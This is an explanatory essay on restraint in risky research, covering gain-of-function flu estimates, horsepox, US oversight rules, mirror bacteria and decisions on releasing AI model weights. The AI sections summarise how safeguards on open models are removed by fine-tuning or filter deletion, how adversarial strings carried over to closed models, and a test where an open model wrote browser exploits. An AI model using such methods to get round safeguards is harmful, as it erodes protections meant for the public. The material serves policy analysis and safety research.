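In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used past laboratory infections to estimate the risk. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes Daniel Rozell's summary of their results. For each year that one high-containment laboratory worked on such viruses, they estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The summary gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, but both ends of that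 range use the higher probability. Combining the lower probability with the lower death toll gives 200 deaths.

Fouchier started from the same infection data and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years, a rate 3 million to 33 million times lower than theirs.

Nearly all of the gap comes from how much each side thought safety precautions reduce the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of ordinary high-containment laboratories, while Fouchier lowered his estimate to account for the special precautions in his own. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 33 billion, those precautions have to cut the risk about 33 million times, as much as seven or eight safeguards would if each stopped nine out of ten accidents and no two failed for the same reason.

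Safeguards sometimes fail together. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance in any year that something makes all the precautions useless, and that the risk is then 1 in 1,000. This possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, over 3,000 times Fouchier's total. Such a mistake is plausible. Epstein describes several lapses that leading US government laboratories reported in 2014, including the contamination of a mild flu strain with deadly H5N1. Someone handling that sample would have had no reason to take special precautions.

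Fouchier fairly pointed out that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. US laboratories reported 639 possible releases of dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else, which is somewhat reassuring. But many of the agents that US laboratories must report, such as anthrax, hardly spread between people. A flu virus adapted to spread through the air might behave very differently.

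Gryphon Scientific, a contractor that studied the question for the US government, later estimated that the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in all such US research was between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles this to include deliberate misuse and multiplies it by four to include other countries, giving 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. If those rates lasted for a century, the chance of at least one pandemic would be between 1.6 and 55 per cent, a range too wide to settle the argument. The extinction risk would be much lower, because most such pandemics would leave many survivors.

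Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, proposed a test that depends less on risk estimates. They took it from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments written after the Second World War. An experiment that endangers human life must offer benefits large enough to offset the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them. The second condition is often easier to judge. If two experiments would answer the same question and only one could start a pandemic, we can choose the safer one without knowing whether the other's risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. But virologists disagree about whether the safer experiments do answer the same question.

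### Horsepox and open biology

The horsepox case involved a private company's vaccine plans and a journal's reviewers. In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had built the horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

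The researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. They also argued that their work was no surprise, since scientists had already built other viruses from synthetic DNA. The journal's committee on dual-use research agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that safer smallpox vaccines already existed or were well advanced, so the work offered little benefit and made it easier for someone to bring smallpox back.

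The two sides had different potential misusers in mind. A government with good virologists probably learned little from the paper, so publishing it added little risk from such governments. The critics worried about people skilled enough to follow a published method but not to invent one, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". News reports had already revealed in 2017 that the synthesis had worked, so the journal was deciding only whether to publish the method. The critics had the better case on that question, because a company can develop a vaccine without publishing every step, and regulators can inspect the details in private.

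Lewis and colleagues recommend anticipating the hazard before the work starts, asking how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most favours the good ones. All three steps were possible with horsepox. The link to smallpox was obvious before anyone ordered the DNA, when the researchers had the least to lose by stopping. By the time a paper reaches a journal, its authors have spent years on it. If one journal declines, they can try another, so editors face the same unilateralist's curse as laboratories.

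Rob Carlson, a physicist who studies the biotechnology industry, has made the best-known case for the opposite approach. Since the early 2000s he has argued for "open biology", saying that the tools are becoming cheap and spreading worldwide whatever governments do. In his view, tight restrictions would push some of the work into a black market, where the authorities could not see it, and leave fewer people able to respond quickly to a new disease.

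This is a strong argument against licensing everyone who wants to use ordinary laboratory tools, but a weaker one against restricting a single dangerous method. A country can have thousands of amateur and professional biologists who share their work freely and still ask a few to keep one protocol to themselves.

### How US rules choose what to review

Reviewers cannot study every project closely, so a rule must specify which features mark a project for extra attention. In 2004 a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed seven "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The advisory board developed an oversight system from these ideas in 2007, but according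 to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board waited for an official response until the bird flu dispute broke out.

Since then the trigger has changed repeatedly.

| Year | What triggers action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed agents, combined with one of seven effects | Officials weigh risks and benefits |
| 2013 | Making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | The health department applies seven conditions |
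| 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | Funding stops until there is a new policy |
| 2017 | Enhancing any pathogen until it could spread widely and cause severe disease | Departments apply eight conditions |
| 2024 | Similar, but including moderate disease, alongside a broader category of dual-use work | Funding agencies and departments review the work |
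| 2026 | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent, if society could suffer serious harm | A funding ban, or outside review if the outcome is only possible |

The 2013 rules allowed scientists to make a dangerous virus only if nature could produce it too. Epstein calls this condition the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of all. The 2017 version required the virus to be a "credible source" of a future pandemic, which could include a virus made by people. The reasoning is that studying a virus can protect people only if they might encounter it some other way, since otherwise the research creates the only danger. The 2024 policy dropped this condition, and Epstein finds the omission hard to explain.

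He was also surprised by how few projects the rules brought to review. The health department reviewed only four in the seven years after 2017. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might produce the kind of enhanced pathogens the rules covered. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, either many professionals didn't know what the rules covered or most of the relevant work wasn't being reviewed.

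The term "gain-of-function" added to the confusion. Strictly, it covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for gain-of-function work in Wuhan, and the NIH official Anthony Fauci denied it. Epstein thinks both were right by their own definitions, because Paul meant work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci meant work that required special review.

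On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The same order suspended federal funding for research that might be dangerous gain-of-function work. The deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September. Officials released one on 28 July 2026.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that either aims at any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. Wain-Hobson (2026), who supports the policy, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven were on Fink's list. If a dangerous outcome is merely possible, a single independent body must check that the work will not fall under the ban. Researchers must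 certify their own projects, the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare harmless, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Much of this system was not yet in place in early October 2026. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body, until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions, and until mid-January 2027 to write the new terms into grants. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. The ban doesn't cover research at private companies that take no federal money. Extending it to them would require a new law or new regulations.

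### Lists against broad definitions

A list of agents is easy to apply because researchers can tell whether they work with a listed virus, but it only covers dangers that someone has already recognised. The 2014 pause named influenza, SARS and MERS, so a scientist who made another virus just as transmissible would have been free to continue.

Rules based on outcomes can also have gaps. Epstein pointed out that the 2024 policy applied to changes to a "pathogen", so it missed work that made a harmless microbe dangerous. It also missed organisms built from scratch. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) finds a similar problem with artificial cells, some of which fall between chemicals and living things, so it is unclear which agency's rules apply. The 2026 policy closes part of the gap by covering any biological agent and naming mirror organisms.

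A broader rule, however, also covers more harmless work. The 2026 definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a plant or spoil food, even ordinary mould. The policy restricts work on such microbes only if it might produce one of the seven outcomes and could also seriously harm society, but researchers must first assess both points. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), a guide for institutions, warns that they will have to check all their biological research, including work nobody had thought risky.

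Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. If 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous, a check that catches 9 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones will flag about 509 projects, of which about 500 are harmless. If each waits 90 days for an answer, the time the policy allows where practicable, the delays could harm vaccine research as well as other work. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* therefore argues for a more precise definition of the experiments that raise concern.

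False alarms are tolerable if the first check is quick and the detailed review can clear a project. The 2026 policy works this way for research where a dangerous outcome is merely possible. But it bans work that meets the full definition, even if the expected benefits are large. Under a footnote, officials should weigh the value of medical countermeasures, and the text exempts the development of essential medical products, though neither provision specifies how much benefit is enough. Researchers who are unsure may drop useful projects to avoid a five-year penalty. Agencies could prevent some of this by publishing examples of clearly allowed work, as the advisory board did in 2016 for disease surveillance and vaccine production.

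### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but some scientists once considered it an attractive goal. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the past hope that such organisms would be safely isolated from other life, so that natural viruses could not infect them in a factory and they could not affect anything outside it.

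In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, that the separation from natural life that had seemed to make mirror bacteria safe could also protect them. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses and other predators that limit natural bacteria might not attack mirror bacteria either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of animal and plant species, including humans.

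Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* sets out the panel's criteria: the nature, size and likelihood of the harm, how easily an accident or deliberate misuse could cause it, and whether countermeasures would work. The panel thought engineers could design safeguards, but that evolution or human error might defeat them. The benefits looked limited because chemists could make useful mirror-image molecules in other ways. The panel concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that the organisms would be safe.

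There was some dissent, mostly about timing and emphasis. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, supported caution but doubted that anyone could build a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has focused on the dangers and should give more attention to possible benefits.

The danger is also uncertain. Mirror bacteria would find fewer usable nutrients, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges, and might grow too slowly to spread. Researchers can't safely settle this by experiment. According to notes from an expert meeting that the British government held in January 2025, many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life came into being. Scientists can still test how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which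 cannot reproduce, and Adamala and colleagues recommend such research.

Official bodies have mostly accepted the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025 and that UNESCO's bioethics committee warned of the risks that year. The 2026 US policy then made creating mirror organisms ineligible for federal funding.

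Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the usual method of adjusting rules as problems appear would fail for mirror life, because there may be few warning signs and the first successful experiment could already be impossible to contain. They want the United States to work with China and other scientific powers and to promise not to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. This promise is easier to make than it would be for an ordinary weapon, because a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first.

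They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and hidden work would make governments suspicious. Adamala and colleagues had already accepted the main information hazard, that a warning might give someone the idea, when they published a 299-page technical report on the danger. Few people, if any, could act on the idea within a decade, and the laboratories moving towards a mirror cell needed to know why they should stop.

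### Why this case drew more agreement

Flu researchers could argue that they were preparing for a natural threat. Suppose H5N1 has a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic naturally in the next ten years, and research would reduce the deaths by a tenth. The research would be worth doing if it raised the chance of an equally bad pandemic by less than about 0.1 percentage points. Mirror bacteria have no known natural source, so research on them would have no such benefit unless someone else made them. H5N1 research arguably passed the "No Blue Sky" test, but mirror bacteria research fails it completely.

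Timing also made restraint easier for mirror life. When the advisory board met in 2011, Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments, and their reputations and future grants were at stake. A ban on mirror organisms stopped no experiment that was close to success. Some of the scientists calling for it had once wanted to create mirror life themselves, so they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the work. Their agreement may be harder to keep if mirror cells become practical and profitable.

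The proposed limit was also easier to accept because it left most of the field alone. Chemists could keep making mirror-image drugs, which last longer in the body, as long as nobody built a mirror cell that could reproduce. Flu research has no such obvious boundary, because the same experiment may be useful for monitoring and dangerous if the virus escapes. Even for mirror life, scientists still have to decide which steps towards a complete cell are acceptable. An early limit could block useful medicines, while a limit just before the finished cell would leave very little time to stop someone who ignored it.

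## Decisions to release or withhold AI systems

AI developers usually decide how openly to release a model after it exists, whereas scientists could call for a ban on mirror bacteria before anyone knew how to make them. Developers face the decision again with each new model. They also have options besides releasing or withholding the whole system, because it has several parts that they can share separately.

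### What a developer can release

A company can publish its training code, its training data, the model's weights, or a paper about its methods. It can also keep all of these private and offer the model through a website or an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the company's computers.

| What outsiders get | What they can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
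| A paper | Learn the method and try to reproduce it | The model |
| Training code | Train a similar model, given data and computers | The trained model |
| Training data | Look for bias, check whether test questions were in the data | The trained model |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own computers | Almost nothing |
| A service | Use the model on the company's terms | Access, monitoring and safety filters |

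A model's weights matter most because they spare users the cost of training. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts that cost at about 6 million dollars for Meta's Llama 2 models. Most models that companies call "open source" are more accurately "open-weight", since their training data and code stay private.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has shared them, because they are a file that anyone can copy. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them within about a week. A developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but it cannot delete the copies people already have or see what they do with them. It also cannot make them install a safer version, and anyone exploiting a flaw in the old version has a good reason to keep it.

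### Bostrom on short-run and long-run effects

In 2017 the leading AI companies still published much of their research. That year, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished the short-term effects of openness from its effects on the arrival of AI more capable than people.

He expected the short-run effects to be good. Extra copies of software cost almost nothing, so publishing it spreads the benefits quickly. A rule that forced every company to publish might reduce investment, because companies would earn less from their ideas. But a single developer that chose to publish would probably speed up progress.

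Bostrom considered two long-term problems: how to make AI systems do what their designers intend (the control problem), and how to get the people who control such systems to use them for the common good (the political problem). Openness makes the control problem harder by shrinking the leading developer's head start. This leaves less time for safety work and makes the developer more likely to lose its lead if it accepts a safe but slower system. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will skip safety work.

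Openness also has advantages for control. Outside researchers can help with safety and may be less biased than the developers. Bostrom thought people could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities. He was less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw.

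On the political problem, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom noted that a small group could still take the lead if everyone shared all the ideas except the last one and the group supplied it.

His verdict therefore depended on what a developer was open about. Sharing safety methods looked clearly good, and openness about goals and governance generally did too. Openness about a system's abilities would help society prepare but might intensify a race. Code and scientific ideas were safer to publish early than late. But if a company plans to stop publishing when AI becomes powerful, its early openness is not a promise to share the benefits.

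### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Bostrom's analysis is too general for a company to use in deciding whether to release a particular model. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating how much an open model adds to the risk of a particular kind of misuse. One of their examples was using AI to find flaws in software automatically.

1. **Threat.** Specify who might cause harm and how. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states look for flaws they can exploit.
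2. **Existing risk.** Describe what attackers can do without open models. They have long had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. **Existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, and many companies pay people who report flaws.
4. **Evidence of added risk.** Compare the open model with older tools and with closed models. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They added that a company offering a closed model would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security researcher's.
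5. **Ease of defence.** Consider how defenders could adapt. AI can improve fuzzing tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions. Here, defenders must continue to have better tools than attackers, and better models must not change the balance dramatically.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had already made abuse much easier and good defences were hard to find. So the method does not automatically favour release. Only one of the seven earlier misuse studies they assessed had covered every step. They noted that the other six could still be right about the danger, but had not shown that open models increased it.

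The conclusion about software flaws now looks out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed. In October, researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI. They gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. A fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, and the model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

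This was a test by researchers, not a crime, but it changes the fourth step and weakens the assumptions in the sixth. Because the 2024 analysis wrote its steps down, anyone can see which parts need redoing.

The method has a serious gap when used to rank existential risks. Kapoor and colleagues left out AI takeover, which they called speculative, and their steps cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also leave out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Some of them work for Z.AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Loss of control is one of the main reasons to rank AI first, and Bostrom's argument about races gives a reason to expect openness to affect it. A dangerous system would also be harder to shut down if thousands of people had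 copies.

### The case for withholding some models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least at first. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, but expected the balance to shift as models became able to help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

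They argued in part that users can remove a model's safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion had a safety filter that anyone could disable by deleting one line of code. Users can also train a model further on their own examples, which can restore abilities the developer tried to suppress or add new ones. Open models can also help people get around the safeguards of other models. Researchers used open models to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4.

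Seger and colleagues had fairly similar views to Kapoor and colleagues about the models of the time, although the two groups seem to contradict each other. Seger and colleagues thought that those models had arguably not reached the level needed for the most extreme risks, and Kapoor and colleagues accepted that the risk would change as models improved. They differ more over what to do when evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted critics of openness to show that it adds risk, while Seger and colleagues wanted developers to assess the risk before releasing a highly capable model, and governments to enforce this where the stakes were high enough.

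Seger and colleagues' rule is better for the most capable models because release is irreversible. It makes less sense for a small model that can do only what older open models already can. Testing such a model as thoroughly would take time and money and reveal little.

### When every small step passes

Marginal risk can mislead when developers measure each release against the one before. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly risk of a catastrophe by 5 per cent of its current level, and a rule blocks any release that raises it by more than 10 per cent. Every release passes, but after 20 of them the risk is about 2.7 times its original level. A rule that measured from a fixed starting point would block the second release, which takes the total increase to 10.25 per cent.

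Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But they also recommend lighter checks for models well below the most capable closed models. Under that advice, the same open model would face an easier review a year later simply because closed models had improved, even if society's defences had not. The closed models may also have monitoring and filters that the open one would lack. It would be better to compare each release with what was available on a fixed date as well as with current alternatives, and to set some limits that don't change as closed models improve.

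### How developers decide now

Many developers now decide model by model whether to publish weights. Epoch AI's list of models shows that Google published the weights of Gemma 4 but offered Gemini 3.1 Pro only as a service. Alibaba has also done both. Meta was among the most vocal supporters of openness in 2023, but it released Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. To estimate the worst that someone could do with such a release, its researchers adapted an open-weight model for biological and cyber misuse and compared its abilities with those of other open and closed models. The company evidently judged the added risk acceptable. This test is much more informative than checking whether the original model refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker would start by removing the refusals.

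In September 2026, OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities for a few testers and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. The company can widen or narrow access as it learns more.

Z.AI combined the two approaches for GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start. But the Firefox result suggests that Z.AI either missed a dangerous ability or considered it acceptable, and the company can no longer withdraw the weights.

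The framework that Z.AI helped to write sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under it, developers can publish the weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. They should classify a model by what a skilled team could make it do, because such a team could remove the safeguards and share the altered version with everyone else. This is a sensible rule, but the framework leaves the classification to overall judgement, and a developer that wants to publish has a reason to classify its model as green.

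### What a lag of a few months is worth

The most capable models are closed, but open ones follow soon after. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability. Other estimates cover different periods and abilities.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of open models |
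|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

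The true lag in general ability may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's own figures are also consistent with a longer lag, because Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

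Supporters of openness can argue that withholding a model achieves little if a similar one will be free within months. Supporters of restraint can reply that defenders need those months to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time. Which argument is stronger depends on how long defenders need.

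Suppose open models match a closed model's new ability after four months. If defenders need six months to prepare, they are exposed to attackers with open models for two months. If the developer had released the weights immediately, defenders would have been exposed for all six months, so withholding the weights removes two-thirds of the exposure. But if the defence takes three years to prepare, withholding shortens the exposure only from 36 months to 32. A short delay therefore helps more against hacking than against engineered pandemics, where defences usually take longer to prepare.

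The delay helps only if defenders use it, which is a good reason to give them early access. Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. A critic quoted in the article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both points are reasonable, since Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most hospitals.

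The lag also depends on developers' choices. If the companies that now publish the weights of their strongest models began withholding them, other companies would gain more time by withholding theirs.

### Making open models safer

Most current safeguards don't survive release, which makes it harder for developers to decide whether to release a model. A few harmful training examples can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Ordinary users can weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model on harmless data. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, often only hides it. Researchers have recovered such knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

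The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist later tampering far better than models that developers patch after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. This could greatly reduce the marginal risk of an open model without restricting who can use it.

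However, a user can get around filtering by putting the missing information in a prompt or letting the model search for documents, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model, but much of what helps a model find security flaws also helps it write good software. Filtering also does little against a system with harmful aims of its own.

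Other ideas are at an earlier stage. Researchers have trained small models that keep certain abilities in separate modules, which a developer could leave out of the public version. Encrypted weights that run only with permission might one day let a developer distribute a model and still keep some control over it, but nobody has shown that this works for the largest models.

### Rules on open weights

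In autumn 2026 the rules for open-weight models were still weak and uneven. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest open models should evaluate them, try to break their safeguards, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Anyone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks takes on a provider's responsibilities. This rule is useful for regulating companies that modify models openly, but a criminal who does so in secret is unlikely to comply.

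China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. Review before release matters most for open models. A voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of the cyber risk from certain closed models, but The Next Web says it reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

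### The danger of concentrated power

Withholding the most capable models gives more power to the companies that own them. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do, even when millions of people rely on it. If advanced AI let its owners permanently dominate everyone else, withholding it could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if doing so prevented every pandemic and cyberattack.

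Publishing a model's weights only partly reduces this danger. The largest open models need expensive computers, so the people with the most hardware can still do the most with them. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised chips. Published weights could also help a would-be tyrant who could not have trained a model.

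Seger and colleagues think developers can preserve many of the benefits of openness without publishing a model, by giving researchers and auditors special access and involving the public in decisions about how AI is developed and used. Auditors who can examine the weights on the developer's premises might discover a hidden loyalty or a dangerous ability.

Giving auditors access to a system whose weights are withheld is a good answer to secrecy but a weaker one to dependence on the company. The company can usually withdraw access, including from a critic or a competitor, whereas nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded. Auditors therefore need a legal right of access and the freedom to report what they find. An audit that finds a company has too much power does not reduce that power, so governments would also need the authority to act on the findings.

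## Weighing lost benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Withholding an AI model or banning an experiment deprives people of its benefits or delays them. Restraint makes sense only if the reduction in risk outweighs that loss. The two are hard to compare because the losses come in familiar units, such as income and years of life, while the gain is often a tiny reduction in the chance of losing everything.

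### Baum's two gambles

Baum starts with a game of Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse to play, but a penniless person with an illness that the money might cure could reasonably accept. He then describes two gambles with AGI and leaves open whether humanity should take them.

In the first scenario, AGI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population is the same with or without AGI. If the chance of success were 51 per cent, the expected population would be 2 per cent higher with AGI, so anyone who cared only about expected population would launch it. They would also accept the same gamble every time it was offered. After ten gambles, the expected population would be 22 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone was still alive would be about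 1 in 840. Most people would take this as a reason not to rely on expected population alone.

In the second gamble, AGI again has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else if nobody builds it. Launching AGI would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if a successful AGI removed every other threat. If it removed none of them, the total risk would be 80 per cent, because humanity would have to survive both dangers. Launching AGI would make extinction less likely only if a successful AGI removed more than two-thirds of the other risk.

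The answer also depends on when the other threats would arrive. If the 60 per cent risk were spread evenly over 1,000 years, less than 3 per cent would fall in the next 30. People could spend those 30 years making AGI safer while adding little to the risk from other causes. A comparison of launching now with never launching leaves out this option.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

A delay is worthwhile if

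cut in extinction risk × value of the future > benefits lost

Lost benefits and reductions in risk can both be measured in years of present welfare, where one year is the total wellbeing of everyone alive today over twelve months. In an invented example, delaying a technology by a year loses 2 per cent of a year's welfare and cuts the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The delay is justified if the future is worth more than 200 years of present welfare. At 100 years, the cut in risk is worth only 1 per cent of a year's welfare, while at 1,000 years it is worth 10 per cent.

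A small change in the discount rate can greatly change the value placed on the future. If welfare stayed at its present level forever, a rate of 1 per cent a year would make the future worth about 100 years of present welfare, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would make it worth about 1,000. Some people discount because they care less about distant generations. Others think all generations matter equally but discount because future generations may never exist, or because nobody can predict how today's decisions will affect them.

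The estimated cut in risk matters just as much. If the delay reduced the risk by only 0.001 points, the future would have to be worth 2,000 years of present welfare.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy made this comparison for science as a whole, to help philanthropists decide whether to fund work that speeds it up. His model compares a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy. It also delays by a year the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when advances in biology let small groups engineer deadly viruses.

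He first works through a rough version, in which a parent cares about a child and a future grandchild. The child is born just as the perils begin, and each year of the perils adds *d* to a person's chance of dying. An extra year of science brings the perils forward by a year, which raises the child's chance of dying by *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes.

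The benefits take longer to arrive, so only the grandchild gets them. Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent in every later year, which improves a lifetime by about 0.125 per cent on his scale. The year of science also adds about 0.19 years to a life expectancy of 72.8, an improvement of about 0.26 per cent. Together these gains are worth 0.386 per cent of a lifetime. The losses equal the gains when 2*d* is that same amount, so *d* is about 0.19 per cent a year.

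The full model covers everyone and allows for delays. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could cross borders within weeks. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that something such as advanced AI changes the world so much that past trends stop being a useful guide, and this chance works like a discount rate.

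Leaving extinction aside, Clancy finds that a dollar spent on science does roughly 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The harms outweigh the benefits only if the perils add more than about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality, depending on the version of the model. The higher figure would mean about one and a half times the Covid deaths of 2021 every year. Clancy derived much lower figures from the 2022 forecasting tournament: 0.0385 percentage points a year for the experts and 0.0021 for the superforecasters. Even with the experts' figure, a dollar spent on science does about 48 times as much good as the dollar given away.

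This conclusion is fairly robust. If the perils began next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even figure in the simpler version of the model would fall only from 0.155 to 0.132 per cent. Even the experts' forecasts would have to be too low by a factor of three or four before ordinary deaths from engineered pandemics outweighed the benefits of science.

### Adding extinction to the model

The verdict is much less certain when the model includes extinction, because extinction also destroys everything that would have followed. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times the superforecasters'. Clancy used two versions of his model to calculate how much the future beyond the present era would have to be worth for pausing science to be the better choice.

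| Forecasts | Extinction risk per year of the perils | Value of the future above which a pause is better |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.023% | About 95 to 470 years of present welfare |
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | About 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare |

Multiplying each risk by the lower value next to it gives the model's value for a year of science, about 2 per cent of a year's welfare with the experts' forecasts and 3 per cent with the superforecasters'. The loss assumed for the hypothetical delay above is therefore realistic.

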